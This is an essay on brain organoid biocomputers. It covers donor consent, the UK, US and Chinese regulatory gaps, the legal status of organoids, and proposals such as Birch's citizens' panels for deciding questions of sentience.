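Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* that a volunteer's consent might not be enough, even if the volunteer understands the company's plan. They call the combination of factual and moral uncertainty about organoids "double uncertainty".

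This uncertainty makes informed consent harder to obtain. Researchers can tell donors that no one knows what is being made, and a donor's right to decide includes the right to accept a risk. But Kataoka and colleagues think that very high uncertainty could make the consent invalid. They consider this a problem for more complex future organoids, and would let researchers describe the chance of consciousness in present ones as very low.

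Better information would not remove their second problem, which concerns the limits of consent itself:

1. Informed consent can largely justify risks to the person who gives it.
2. If an organoid has a morally significant form of consciousness, research may harm the organoid, which is a third party.
3. A donor's right to decide does not extend to harming a third party.
4. So the donor's consent cannot justify that harm, and ethical oversight has to establish separately whether it is reasonable.

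They compare this to research that puts human cells into animals, where the cell donor cannot settle how researchers may treat the animal.

A donor can refuse, for any reason, to let the company use the cells, but cannot give it permission to make a sentient device suffer. This holds even if the donor is like a parent, who can consent to some risks for a child, because parents are supposed to use that power in the child's interest. A similar role would give donors a reason to protect the organoid and would not let them sign away its protection.

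Kataoka and colleagues argue that donors should not give cells for organoids that might be conscious unless researchers promise suitable protection, because donors could become complicit in unethical research. They propose project-specific consent, an explanation of both kinds of uncertainty, and precautions to fulfil the promise. But nobody can honestly promise that an organoid will not suffer. The company could instead promise something it can check, such as keeping brainstem tissue out of the device and silencing the neurons before disposal.

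If a donor withdraws consent, the donor's interests could conflict with the organoid's. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* recommends that donors keep the option to withdraw as new applications arise. If the donor whose cells are in the example device withdrew while it was running, destroying the tissue, the obvious response, might harm the device if it were sentient. In that case, the donor's rights over the cells would not settle what the company should do. The consent form could at least specify whether withdrawal only stops the company from growing more organoids or also requires it to destroy the ones it already has.

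## Laws and guidelines: who decides today

If a donor's consent cannot justify harming a sentient organoid, someone else has to judge whether the harm is acceptable. In the United Kingdom and the United States, no one is responsible for making that judgment when a private company owns the tissue. A company could grow the example device from adult cells, train it, rent it out and throw it away without having to show anyone that it feels nothing. China's rules come closer to requiring a review, though the company's own committee would carry it out.

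The existing rules differ in force. Laws apply to everyone in a country, and authorities can punish people who break them. Funding conditions apply only to those who accept the money. Voluntary guidance binds nobody directly, although funders and journals can give it some force by turning away researchers who ignore it. Nearly everything official bodies have written specifically about neural organoids is voluntary guidance.

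### Obtaining the cells

Binding law matters most when the cells are donated. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the company would need the donor's consent under the Human Tissue Act 2004. The Human Tissue Authority licenses establishments that remove, store and use donated cells for research. But the Act excludes material created outside the body, so the authority has no power over the stem-cell line made from the donated cells or the organoids grown from it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that Parliament passed the Act after hospitals had kept patients' organs without proper consent, and that lawmakers had no reason in 2004 to think about organoids.

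Using an embryonic cell line would involve more oversight bodies. Researchers need a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to work on the embryo, and must deposit the resulting line in the UK Stem Cell Bank. The bank's steering committee reviews projects that use the line, although the bank is not a statutory regulator and its code of practice is voluntary.

Germany is stricter and allows researchers to use only imported embryonic stem cell lines derived before 1 May 2007. A federal institute must approve each project. These restrictions do not cover reprogrammed adult cells. In the United States, the main federal limits on embryonic cells are funding conditions. Federal money cannot pay for research that creates or destroys embryos, and the National Institutes of Health funds work only on approved lines, which come from surplus embryos that fertility patients donated.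 Organoids from adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level.

Two devices with identical tissue could therefore need very different permissions because the cells in one came from an embryo and the cells in the other came from skin. This difference makes sense if the aim is to protect embryos, but it does nothing to protect the finished device, whose capacity for pain, if it has any, does not depend on where its cells came from.

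### Growing and training the tissue

Once the company has a cell line, UK law does not require anyone to approve the organoids, the links between them or the closed loop. If the project were at a university, an ethics committee, funder or tissue bank might examine it, but there is no national guidance on neural organoids for them to follow. The Nuffield Council heard that people who make these decisions do not always feel confident about them.

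Different rules would apply if a researcher transplanted one of the device's organoids into a mouse. In Great Britain, the establishment, the researcher and the project would each need a license under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, and a local welfare body would have to review the project first. Guidance that the government endorsed in 2016 also recommends specialist scrutiny of work that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way.

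These licensing rules protect the mouse. The 1986 Act covers living vertebrates other than humans, and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it does not cover an organoid made of human cells. A scientist who put the organoid in a computer instead of a mouse would not need any of these licenses.

American universities have a similar division of labor. One committee reviews research on human subjects, another reviews animal research, and some universities have a third for stem-cell research. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's report *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, published in September 2026, points out that these committees examine one proposal at a time and only when researchers submit it. If a laboratory added ten organoids to its array every year, a committee could reasonably treat each addition as minor, and nobody would ask whether an array of a hundred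 needed a different kind of review.

Many stem-cell committees use the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. The guidelines sort research into categories, from work that researchers only have to report to work they should not do. Research on organoids in a dish needs only reporting, however complex the tissue is. A university could therefore run the example device without a specialist review and still comply with the guidelines.

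### Selling computing time and disposing of the tissue

Medical regulators would have to approve an organoid before doctors could implant it in a patient. The example device treats no one, so it would not need their approval, and no other regulator in Britain or the United States is responsible for licensing the rental of living neural tissue.

Remote access also separates the people who keep the tissue alive from the people who decide what happens to it. The Nuffield Council reports that FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month, gives selected research groups free access, and does not require users to disclose their plans for the organoids. A university committee can read a protocol and ask about the stimulation. If the owner of the example device adopted FinalSpark's policy, a customer could send the tissue random pulses all night without explaining why.

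The Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse requests from abroad if the intended use would be illegal in the UK or fall short of accepted UK ethical standards. This could stop an animal experiment that British law would not allow. It would do much less to restrict biocomputing, because Britain has no law against it and no agreed standard for it.

Patent law is unusual in requiring officials to consider morality. In the UK and the European Union, an invention is not patentable if its commercial use would be contrary to public policy or morality. The main dispute over stem cell patents so far has been about embryos. Since a European court decision in 2011, inventions that require destroying human embryos have not been patentable, while those based on reprogrammed adult cells can be. An examiner could in principle ask whether renting out possibly sentient tissue is immoral.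 But a patent only allows its owner to stop others from copying an invention, so refusing one would not prevent a company from building the device, and would leave its competitors free to build it too.

When the company disposes of the device, it would have to follow the rules on biological waste. These rules exist to prevent infection and contamination, so a technician can usually comply by killing the tissue with bleach or steam. No rule requires anyone to stop the neurons from firing first, although doing so would cost little.

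The table follows a device made from adult cells by a private company that takes no public money.

| Step | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the donor's cells | Consent and a licensed establishment, by law | Consent rules that depend on who collects the cells and who pays | Ethics review, by law |
| Making the cell line | No approval required by law | No federal approval | Part of the same review |
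| Growing and linking organoids | No approval required by law | No federal approval | Review by the company's own committee, with the 2025 organoid guideline to consult |
| Closed-loop training | No approval required by law | No federal approval | The same committee |
| Renting out computing time | No specific approval | No specific approval | Unclear, because the review rules concern research and development |
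| Disposal | Waste rules | Waste rules | Waste rules |

### Companies outside research review

A university researcher who ignored the ISSCR guidelines could lose a grant or have a paper rejected. These penalties have little effect on a company that is funded by investment and rental income and doesn't need to publish. The Nuffield Council notes that more organoid research is moving into the private sector, where there may be no established ethics review. In the United States, private money can pay for work that federal funding rules exclude.

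Public and private funding are not completely separate. The US National Science Foundation has invested millions of dollars in biocomputing projects, and an Australian defense grant supported work with Cortical Labs. Governments could make such grants conditional on an outside review of the tissue's possible sentience. Although this condition would not cover companies with only private investors, it would require no new legislation.

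The Nuffield Council wants research institutions, including commercial ones, to keep a record of every neural organoid project. Each institution would log its projects with its own research governance team and update the record if plans changed. This would be useful at a university with thousands of staff, where the administration may not know what every laboratory is growing. A start-up with twelve employees already knows what it is growing, and its record would help outsiders only if the company had to show it to someone. The council concedes that without a new law, nobody could compel researchers to submit data to a national register.

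China deals with companies more directly. In 2023, ten government and scientific bodies jointly issued trial measures on science and technology ethics review. The measures require review of research and development that uses human biological samples, and of work that does not directly involve people or animals but could create ethical risks to life and health, the environment or public order. They make companies, universities and hospitals responsible for reviewing their own work. An organization in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research enters ethically sensitive areas. This requirement would almost certainly cover a company that wires human brain tissue to a computer.

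This closes much of the gap that exists in Britain and the United States, at least on paper. But the company has to provide the committee's staff, offices and funding, which gives the committee an obvious reason not to stop a profitable project, though it may still be willing to do so.

### What the guidance covers

The oldest of the major reports, written by a committee of the US National Academies in 2021, predates DishBrain, the CL1 and Pașca's pain assembloid, and is now mainly of historical interest. The committee judged that organoids were extremely unlikely to have anything scientists would recognize as consciousness or pain in the foreseeable future. It concluded that they had no more moral standing than other human neural tissue in a dish, but that people would need to reconsider this as organoids became more complex. Participants at Asilomar warned that the academies write such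 reports only when someone pays for them, and may never write another on organoids.

The ISSCR's 2025 guidelines state that there is no evidence of "consciousness or pain perception" in organoids. They advise researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories assemble several of them. The example device fits this description fairly well, but a committee cannot check whether researchers are aware of an issue, and the guidelines do not specify a size, age or pattern of activity at which a project should need review rather than only reporting. Hyun, whose main concern is large arrays of organoids, chaired the organoid subcommittee for the 2021 edition, yet a university still only has to report such an array.

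The society has also substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. Several participants at Asilomar thought sentience might be outside the society's expertise.

China's 2025 guideline on human organoids goes further, and the Nuffield Council believes it is the first anywhere to focus specifically on organoid research. WANG and LIU (2025) report in *Ethical Guideline for Organoid Research* that the science ministry set stricter standards for brain organoids and embryo models than for other kinds. According to an English commentary summarized by the Nuffield Council, the guideline calls for specialized ethics committees and the use of several methods to monitor brain organoids for signs of emerging consciousness. Researchers would record the tissue's electrical activity and check the results against other biological markers.

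Accounts of the guideline differ on whether it sets numerical limits. *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids modeling* (Long and Han, 2026) lists caps on the proportion of human cells in animals among the guideline's requirements, while the commentary says the guideline sets no numerical thresholds. Both could be right if the guideline requires a cap but leaves someone else to set the number.

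The lack of a numerical threshold is a bigger problem for consciousness, because no test of consciousness has a validated cut-off for tissue in a dish. A committee that monitored an organoid with several methods would still not know at what reading to stop the experiment.

The guideline may also be less binding than Long and Han's word "mandating" implies. When the ministry published guidelines on brain–computer interfaces and human–animal chimeras in 2024, it offered them to institutions and researchers "for reference". If the organoid guideline has the same standing, a company could depart from it without breaking the law. But the company must set up an ethics committee, which would presumably still consult the guideline. The guideline would therefore have more influence than similar guidance would have over a British company with no such committee.

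### British and international plans

On 12 May 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published nine recommendations for the UK. Its working group considered present organoids to be models of the brain rather than brains, lacking the biological complexity that might indicate sentience, and concluded that new legislation would be premature. The group also warned that if the government waits too long, scientists would not know what the law was likely to allow, and an alarming experiment could push Parliament into a hasty ban. The group therefore asked the government to work out in advance how it could regulate new biotechnologies quickly, preferably with criteria that apply to several of them at once.

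In the meantime, the group wants guidance that identifies signs of possible sentience. A sign would prompt a closer ethical review and would not imply that the research was wrong or should stop. The group suggested three kinds of feature as a starting point:

- biological complexity comparable to that of humans or legally protected animals;
- the way researchers use the tissue, including connection to a computer that lets it interact with an environment;
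- the aim of the research, such as reproducing responses to pain.

The example device has the second feature, and Pașca's assembloid arguably has the third. Because the list covers what people do with the tissue as well as what it is made of, it could flag a biocomputer made from ordinary organoids. The list would work better for screening than a cell count or a comparison with fetal age, but the group has not decided how many features should lead to a review or who would conduct it.

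A new body has now taken over that work. Regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientific organizations will write best-practice guidance together, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' announcement *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (29 October 2026). Members include the Human Tissue Authority and the Home Office unit that licenses animal experiments. They expect to work toward a shared understanding of what sentience means in this context, and their remit includes organoids combined with computers. The guidance will be voluntary, even though some of the organizations writing it have legal powers over other kinds of research.

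The international effort is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, Pașca, Arlotta and other scientists, ethicists and lawyers called in the journal Science for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide," the field. They wanted more centralized oversight, guidance that keeps up with the science and a joint approach to public engagement. The meeting at Asilomar the same month tried to work out what form such a process would take.

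Participants there thought current organoids were unlikely to be sentient because they lack sense organs, a means of acting on the world, an internal state to regulate, and connections between the thalamus and cortex. A closed loop gives an organoid at least a crude way to sense and act on the world. Participants suggested comparing organoids with simple animals, tracking features such as sustained oscillations, and defining combinations of size, complexity and function that would require a review, but they did not choose any thresholds.

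They also asked what moral status a hybrid of organoid and machine would have, and how people should think about creating and destroying neural tissue purely for computing. The report calls these questions largely theoretical but says oversight should anticipate them.

However, its plan for the next two to three years gives them a low priority. The first draft of the guidelines would cover animal welfare in transplant research, donor consent, misuse, communication and medical use, but not the welfare of the organoids themselves. The report assigns defining thresholds for sentience to a separate academic discussion, and recommends that work on the guidelines not normally wait for it.

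This is sensible, because mice with transplants can already suffer and donors are already giving cells, whereas the organoids probably feel nothing. But a company seeking advice about the example device would find plenty on the donor's consent and on how to describe the product, and little on whether the product might be harmed. Most of the working groups also favored guidance over binding rules, with compliance encouraged by journals, funders and professional societies, which are the institutions a private company can most easily ignore.

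### Property, human tissue or legal person

English and American law broadly divide the world into persons, who can hold rights, and things, which persons can own. In practice, the example device is a thing. The company can buy the cell line under a contract and sell, rent or destroy the tissue. The donor would probably have no claim to it. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a patient sued over a valuable cell line that researchers made from his spleen. California's highest court ruled that he could sue his doctor for failing to tell him about the commercial plans, but not for taking his property.

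The two British laws that might have given the device special status also do not cover it, because it is neither human tissue under the 2004 Act nor a protected animal under the 1986 Act.

Some legal scholars have considered whether an organoid could be a legal person. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from juridical persons, such as companies, which have legal rights because the law grants them. One argument for treating a future organoid as a natural person draws on the legal definition of death. In many countries, people are legally dead once their brains have permanently stopped working, even if a machine keeps their hearts beating. If a working brain distinguishes a living person from a dead body, perhaps a sufficiently brain-like organoid is a living person too.

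The argument has a gap, because the rules on death determine when an existing person's life has ended and do not imply that a new person exists wherever there is brain activity. Legal personhood also generally begins at birth, and an organoid is never born. Yokoro's claim that a self-sustaining organoid could be a human animal might give lawmakers a moral reason to change this rule, but it would not show that current law covers organoids.

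Juridical personhood is easier to grant because it doesn't depend on biology. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with guardians to act for it. A parliament could do the same for the example device today. This would not be evidence that the device has experiences, just as the New Zealand law is not evidence that the river does. In practice, it would mainly allow someone to go to court on the device's behalf. The choice of guardian would be important because the company knows the device best but earns money from keeping it in use.

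Animal law shows that moral and legal status can differ widely. In 2022, New York's highest court refused to order the release of Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, ruling that the right to challenge unlawful detention belongs to human beings. The judges did not dispute that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion. Joshua Jowitt, a legal scholar who later served on the Nuffield working group, has used the case to argue that the law should not leave organoids in the same position if they develop morally important capacities.

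Parliament could protect organoids without making them persons, as it already does for animals. A 2021 review used eight criteria to assess evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and Parliament then recognized these animals as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The committee that the Act created examines how government policy affects animals. Adding neural organoids to the Act might therefore require ministers to consider them, but it would not require private companies to do so.

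Some ethicists have suggested adding organoids to the 1986 Act. This would have more effect because experimenters would then need licenses, but it might not cover the example device throughout its life. The Act regulates procedures with a scientific or educational purpose, so the company would probably need a license while testing whether the device could learn. Once the device was doing paid work for customers, the company could argue that it no longer needed one.

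## Who should have the authority to decide

Someone has to settle three questions before the owner of the example device can know whether to keep renting it out. Whether the device feels anything is a factual question, and which properties would give it moral status is a moral one. How much protection to require, and who should pay for it, is a political question, because people who agree about the facts and the ethics can still disagree about what to give up to protect the device.

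Expertise in one of these questions does not give anyone authority over the others. A neuroscientist may be the best judge of whether the tissue has started to cycle between sleep and waking, but has no special insight into whether experience without pleasure or pain matters morally. A philosopher who has studied that moral question for years has no special right to decide that a company should lose its income. A parliament can ban the rental, but its vote does not determine whether the tissue is conscious.

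Authority cannot make a moral claim true. If a legislature decided that suffering in a brain organoid does not matter, it could be wrong. A public body has authority only over which moral view its rules will assume, and the possibility that this view is wrong is a reason to make its decisions easy to revise.

A good decision-maker would need relevant knowledge, independence from anyone who gains by a particular answer, and the power to enforce and change its decisions. It would also need legitimacy, meaning that the people who have to live with its decisions have good reason to accept its right to make them. The table is a rough assessment of seven candidates.

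| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Power to enforce and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The makers | Best on the device itself | Low, since they profit from its use | Little beyond ownership | Can change the device at once, but need not |
| Expert panels | Best on the evidence for sentience | Varies with their ties to the field | Weak on values and costs | Advisory |
| Research ethics committees | Good on single projects | Partial | Limited to their own institution | Can stop a project where review is compulsory |
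| Cell donors | Good on their own values | Usually high | Strong over their own cells | Can refuse at the start, but do little later |
| Courts and legislatures | Mostly from experts | High for courts, mixed for politicians | Strong | Can compel a company, but slowly |
| Citizens' panels | Good on values, from experts on science | High | Fairly strong if representative | Advisory |
| An international body | Good on the whole field | Depends on its funders | Weak without backing from governments | Advisory, on most proposals |

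### The makers

In *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2023), Kagan and five academics, including Gyngell and the ethicist Julian Savulescu, recommend three steps for developing the technology. Researchers should first agree on what words such as "sentience" and "intelligence" mean, then look for objective measures of morally important properties, and finally work out how to get the most benefit for the least risk.

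Kagan and his co-authors argue for doing ethics alongside the experiments, partly because better measures of consciousness are needed. Existing measures, such as the perturbational complexity index, would also rise in systems that nobody considers conscious. Kagan and his co-authors think it "entirely likely" that researchers will find better ones only by developing the technology further. They therefore want scientists to anticipate morally significant properties and adjust as evidence comes in. They oppose "obstructive precautionary measures" adopted with too little attention to possible benefits, which include better models of brain disease, fewer animal experiments and computers that use less energy.

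They have a point, because researchers can't validate a measure on tissue they aren't allowed to grow. The makers also see changes in the tissue first and can alter the device the same day. But the argument supports research more than commerce. A laboratory could look for better measures by closely studying a few cultures, while renting out hundreds of devices would help only if the company recorded what happened in them and shared the data. The order of the steps is also awkward. Researchers would agree on terms and find measures before weighing risks and benefits, but Cortical Labs began selling its machines before either of the first two steps had happened.

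Kagan declared in the paper that he owns shares in Cortical Labs and is an inventor on related patents. His co-authors all work at universities or research institutes, and the paper reports that nobody received funding or other incentives for taking part. They are not obvious allies of the company, since Savulescu had already co-written the three-tier proposal for restricting organoid research and Tsutomu Sawai has studied what donors and the public object to. Their involvement makes the paper more credible, but it doesn't make the company independent, because the company can ignore them.

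The paper also favors the view that moral status depends mainly on the capacity for a wide range of good and bad experiences, so even human-like intelligence would not be enough by itself. Many philosophers would agree, but the view is also convenient for a company that sells intelligence, because intelligence alone would not give its products moral status.

Kagan and colleagues want a dialogue with the public about where the ethical boundaries lie, and do not claim that the makers should decide. In Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, Tamra Lysaght, one of the ethicists, calls their paper a "starting framework". Kagan and colleagues do not say what should happen if the public wants a boundary that the company does not.

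### Experts and ethics committees

Some of the best-qualified people in the field have doubted their right to make the rules. Lius reports in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* that Hank Greely and 16 colleagues met in 2024 to write ethical recommendations for organoid research. Instead, the neuroscientists and bioethicists began to wonder whether they had "the knowledge, background, [and] the legitimacy to make these guidelines". More expertise could have resolved their doubt about knowledge without giving them legitimacy.

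They responded by inviting more kinds of people to the Asilomar meeting the following year. Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids* reports that nearly 70 people came from the United States, Europe and Asia, including patient advocates, legal scholars, journalists and journal editors. According to KIOS, scientists and patient advocates often stressed the need for quick answers and cures, while bioethicists were more likely to talk about guardrails. But an invited group, however varied, does not represent the public.

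The case for giving experts a large role is that nobody else can assess the evidence. Most legislators, unlike neuroscientists, cannot tell a learned expectation from neural fatigue. The danger is that experts will settle the political question while appearing to answer only the factual one. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, calls this the "tyranny of expert values". His example is the advice that led Britain to close its schools in March 2020. Scientific advisers recommended closures to keep hospitals from running out of intensive care beds, implicitly judging that this was worth the harm to children. Birch objects that a small group used its own values to make a trade-off that affected everyone, though he does not say the advisers were wrong.

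A panel of neuroscientists that declared the example device "safe to rent" would be doing something similar. Birch thinks adding ethicists would not solve the problem. Ethicists can explain how values conflict and propose consistent ways to resolve those conflicts, but they have no special knowledge of how much weight each value deserves. Someone who believes in moral expertise would disagree, but would still have to explain how non-experts could identify the experts.

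Experts can reduce the danger by reporting how confident they are and leaving the trade-offs to others. Birch recommends the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, which runs from very low to very high confidence. A panel might report high confidence that silencing the device's neurons reduces the risk of suffering more than anesthesia does, and low confidence that the tissue can suffer at all. At least some of the panel's members should be consciousness researchers with no connection to organoid laboratories.

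Experts can also misjudge how soon a problem will arise. Insoo Hyun told KIOS that when he worked on guidelines for the stem cell society about five years earlier, "we had a let's wait and see attitude", but the field then reached the worrying stage "rather quickly". Expert judgments about organoids should therefore expire after a set period.

Research ethics committees already have some of the powers that expert panels lack. They can question researchers, ask for changes and refuse permission. Once an organoid becomes a sentience candidate, Birch would have these committees weigh the expected harms of the research against its benefits, in a review modeled on the one for sentient animals. US rules require animal research committees to include at least one member from outside the institution.

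However, most of the other members usually work for the institution whose project they are judging, and a company's committee would depend on the company. Committees are also poorly suited to deciding what level of risk society should accept, and two of them could easily reach opposite answers about identical devices. One working group at the 2025 Asilomar Conference proposed a permanent consultation service to help committees with difficult cases, which would improve their knowledge without making them more independent. Committees seem best suited to applying rules made by others.

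### Donors, courts and legislatures

Donors have a strong claim to decide whether anyone may use their cells, but a much weaker claim to decide what happens to the finished device. If the device has moral status, a donor's consent cannot justify harming it. Giving donors the final decision would also let one person's moral views determine how thousands of devices are treated, since one volunteer's cells could supply every device a company makes.

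Birch would leave lawmaking to elected representatives, because legislatures can compel companies to obey and voters can remove legislators. But he would not rely on them alone. Election campaigns are mostly about taxes, spending and other policies with immediate effects, so voters rarely judge a candidate's position on a subject like organoids. Parties also have an incentive to favor people who can vote over prisoners, children, animals and anyone else who cannot.

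Similarly, the political theorist Robert Garner argues in *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?* that democracy does not guarantee animals strong protection, because their protection depends on whether enough citizens care about them. Organoids would probably fare worse than many animals, since millions of voters live with a dog but hardly any will ever see an organoid.

Courts are more independent of companies and elections, but they apply existing law to cases that someone brings. The law treats the example device as property, so it is hard to see who could bring a case on its behalf today. Courts would be more useful as a check on other decision-makers, for instance by hearing an appeal against a regulator that ignored evidence.

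### Citizens' panels

Birch's alternative is to divide the work between experts and a randomly chosen group of citizens. Experts judge whether something is a sentience candidate, and the citizens judge which precautions are proportionate. In outline, the procedure would work as follows:

1. An expert panel assesses the evidence and decides whether the device is a sentience candidate.
2. Policymakers and their advisers publish a shortlist of feasible precautions, and affected groups can require the panel to consider others.
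3. At least 150 citizens hear the evidence. They can vote to bring in extra members to speak for anyone whom the decision would especially affect.
4. The citizens split into groups of 10 to 25 to question experts and deliberate, and then meet again to vote.
5. Elected representatives adopt, amend or overturn the recommendation.

The citizens would ask four questions about each precaution. Is it permissible in principle, given human rights and widely shared values? Is it adequate, meaning that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, failing that, by as much as any permissible option could? Is it reasonably necessary, or would something less burdensome be enough? And is it consistent with how society handles comparable risks?

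Silencing the example device's neurons before disposal would easily pass most of these tests, but it would be inadequate if the citizens were worried about training. A ban on renting the device might be adequate, but it might be unnecessary if a rule against sleep-wake cycles reduced the risk enough. The ban might also seem inconsistent in a country that lets restaurants boil lobsters alive, though the inconsistency could equally be a reason to protect lobsters.

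Birch became more confident in such panels after answering questions at the Nuffield Council's public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022. He had worried about "expertise laundering", in which experts present their opinions to the public and get them back as the will of the people. In his account, the participants accepted the experts' science but often disagreed with them about values. They noticed, for example, that editing animals to resist disease could be used to make farming more intensive. The council's later expert report repeatedly described intensive farming as "entrenched", and gave this as a reason to consider changing the animals instead of their conditions. This is Birch's impression of a few events, but it is a good example of ordinary people questioning something that experts took for granted.

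One objection is that most people know too little neuroscience. Lius reports that in a 2021 survey by John Evans, 38 percent of American respondents believed an organoid could share its donor's thoughts. Birch replies that citizens would contribute their knowledge of human experience and of how much different kinds of suffering and loss matter, and would not be asked to settle scientific disputes. This works only if they believe the experts' briefing. Some may still think the device shares its donor's thoughts and vote accordingly.

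The panel's small size is another problem. Polling companies usually question at least 1,000 people and still have to adjust the results. A panel of 150 might not include anyone with a rare brain disease that organoid research could help to treat. The power to bring in extra members partly solves this.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's more basic objection is that people outside the panel have not heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion, so expecting them to accept the result means asking them to defer to reasons they do not understand. She imagines a panel that becomes convinced veganism should be compulsory while most of the public remains opposed. Birch agrees that nobody should defer to a panel on something so radical. He thinks deference is more reasonable on narrower questions that start from wide agreement, such as how to avoid causing pointless suffering. If a panel's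 recommendation contradicted a government's central policies, he would consider a referendum as a last resort. The example device is probably a narrow enough case for deference, since few people's way of life depends on such devices.

Whoever writes the shortlist also has a lot of influence. Birch notes that experts chose the options for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, and that some radical ones were apparently missing, including the Green Party's plan for a carbon tax of £500 per tonne. He proposes publishing the list early and letting affected groups add to it. The example device's owner would have lawyers ready to suggest milder options, but nobody would suggest stricter ones on the device's behalf.

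Even the split between facts and values may be less clear than the procedure requires. Wandrey and Halina, in *Sentience and society*, object that Birch takes too little account of the values already present in science. The objection seems right about the expert stage, because calling the device a sentience candidate includes a judgment about which risks it would be irresponsible to ignore. Two scientists could agree on every recording and still disagree about that judgment, because one worries more about suffering and the other about delaying useful work. Birch (2025), in *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*, describes the line he wants as "pragmatic", and where to draw a pragmatic line depends partly on what people want it to achieve.

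One partial solution is to reverse the order of the first steps. The citizens could decide how strong the evidence should be before precautions begin, and experts could then judge whether the evidence about the device meets that standard. The experts' values would still affect how they read ambiguous recordings, but they would no longer decide alone how much risk is too much.

Other critics expect citizens to be too lenient. Vera-Espinoza and Esquivel-Marín argue that panels are likely to have speciesist biases that reduce precaution to "mere harm-management", even for animals that undoubtedly feel. Adenitire worries that seeking agreement among very different moral views will produce only a minimal standard of protection. Both criticisms concern animals, and for organoids the bias could go the other way. Organoids are made of human cells, and many people feel uneasy about them for reasons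 that have little to do with suffering. A panel might therefore give a mouse less protection than a device that feels nothing.

### An international body

Companies could easily avoid national rules. A company could keep the example device in one country, rent it to customers in another, and move the incubators if the first country required a license. An international body could at least find out what exists. One working group at Asilomar complained that nobody knows how much organoid research is taking place because there is "no central repository".

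Experience with human genome editing supports creating such a body, but also shows what can go wrong. From 2015, the World Health Organization (WHO), national academies and other groups studied the ethics of editing genes that children would inherit, and helped build agreement that it was still too risky. But their guidance overlapped and was not fully consistent, and no single organization was responsible for following developments. According to one participant at Asilomar, few if any of these groups still give the subject regular attention.

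The WHO and UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, are established and have global reach. But they have to work around disputes between governments, and may not want to follow one small field for decades. A new body could concentrate on organoids, but would begin without a reputation, staff or reliable income. Its funders would also influence its priorities. Governments might press it to avoid controversy, companies would have a conflict of interest, and philanthropists could stop giving.

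The working groups wanted to avoid dominance by Western countries, but this makes agreement harder. Participants noted that some countries treat research on monkeys and apes as a national priority while others are banning it. If regional groups reached different conclusions about organoids, it is unclear who could settle the matter. Some participants thought the body should recommend regulation where guidance failed, but not regulate anything itself. Greely told Undark that most people seemed to want something "looking at this field", but that he saw no obvious consensus on what it should be or what "looking at" meant.

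With so little agreement, an international body would probably be better at collecting evidence and proposing shared warning signs than at deciding whether a company may rent out a particular device. National regulators would still have to make and enforce that decision.

### Who could speak for the device

The device cannot take part in this decision, though it would have more at stake than anyone else if it can feel. The Asilomar working groups wanted to include stakeholders ranging from patient advocates to animal welfare experts, but nobody on their list represents organoids. A guardian could make decisions on the device's behalf, or an advocate could argue for it without the power to decide. Comparisons with patients, animals and embryos suggest that an advocate would be more useful.

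Birch begins his book with Kate Bainbridge, who became unresponsive at 26 after an inflammation of her brain and spinal cord. For about five months her carers presumed she was unconscious and explained nothing to her, not even her feeding tube. Once she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful some of the treatment had been. Her case shows why somebody should speak for those who can't respond, and why people who have recovered from that condition are qualified to do it. Birch suggests that a citizens' panel could bring in such people, or the relatives of patients who have not recovered.

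No one can describe from experience what being an organoid is like. A patient's relatives may know what the patient used to want, but the device has no earlier wishes to consult. The human donor cannot take the relatives' place, because sharing the device's DNA does not let the donor know what, if anything, it feels.

Birch would also let panels bring in people to represent animals. These representatives can learn something about an animal's interests from what it eats, avoids and works to obtain. A guardian for an organoid computer would have only its neurons' spikes as evidence and could not tell from them whether more or less stimulation would be better for it, so any decision in its "best interests" would be a guess.

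Nobody has to work out what an embryo wants in order to protect it. The prospective parents can consent to research, and laws such as the 14-day limit restrict it. Birch thinks that if the main purpose of that limit were to avoid research on sentient embryos, lawmakers could extend it considerably. The limit reflects other moral disagreements, so regulators should not apply the same number to organoid computers. They could still use the same method and prohibit specific features in advance, without claiming to know what any device would prefer.

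An advocate would fit well alongside such rules, making the best case that the device is at risk without pretending to know its wishes. The advocate would need access to the raw recordings and the right to request a review and add stricter options to a citizens' panel's shortlist. A regulator should choose the advocate and pay the salary from license fees, because an advocate hired by the company would share its conflict of interest. An advocate could exaggerate the danger to justify the job, but this is less worrying than it would be with a guardian, because an advocate can only make arguments, which others would be free to reject.

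### The burden of proof

Because no accepted test for sentience exists, a rule about who has the burden of proof would decide the outcome in advance, even though it looks purely procedural. Critics would always lose if they had to prove that the example device is sentient before anyone restricted it, and so would the company if it had to prove that the device is not sentient.

Birch's framework sets the standard in between, at evidence that makes sentience a realistic possibility. In his précis of the book, Birch supports caution by noting that overconfidence about the absence of sentience has repeatedly led people to neglect serious risks. Bainbridge's case is a good example. But this record may be biased, because some patients recover and reveal that their doctors were wrong, while nobody comes back to report that they felt nothing. Mistakes in the other direction, such as abandoning useful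 research on tissue that felt nothing, are harder to discover.

Żuradzki asks Birch to take more account of differences between policy areas when justifying the priority on avoiding under-attribution. The request seems reasonable, because it makes sense to require more evidence before restricting a laboratory that studies a fatal childhood disease than before restricting the owner of the example device, even if both use identical tissue.

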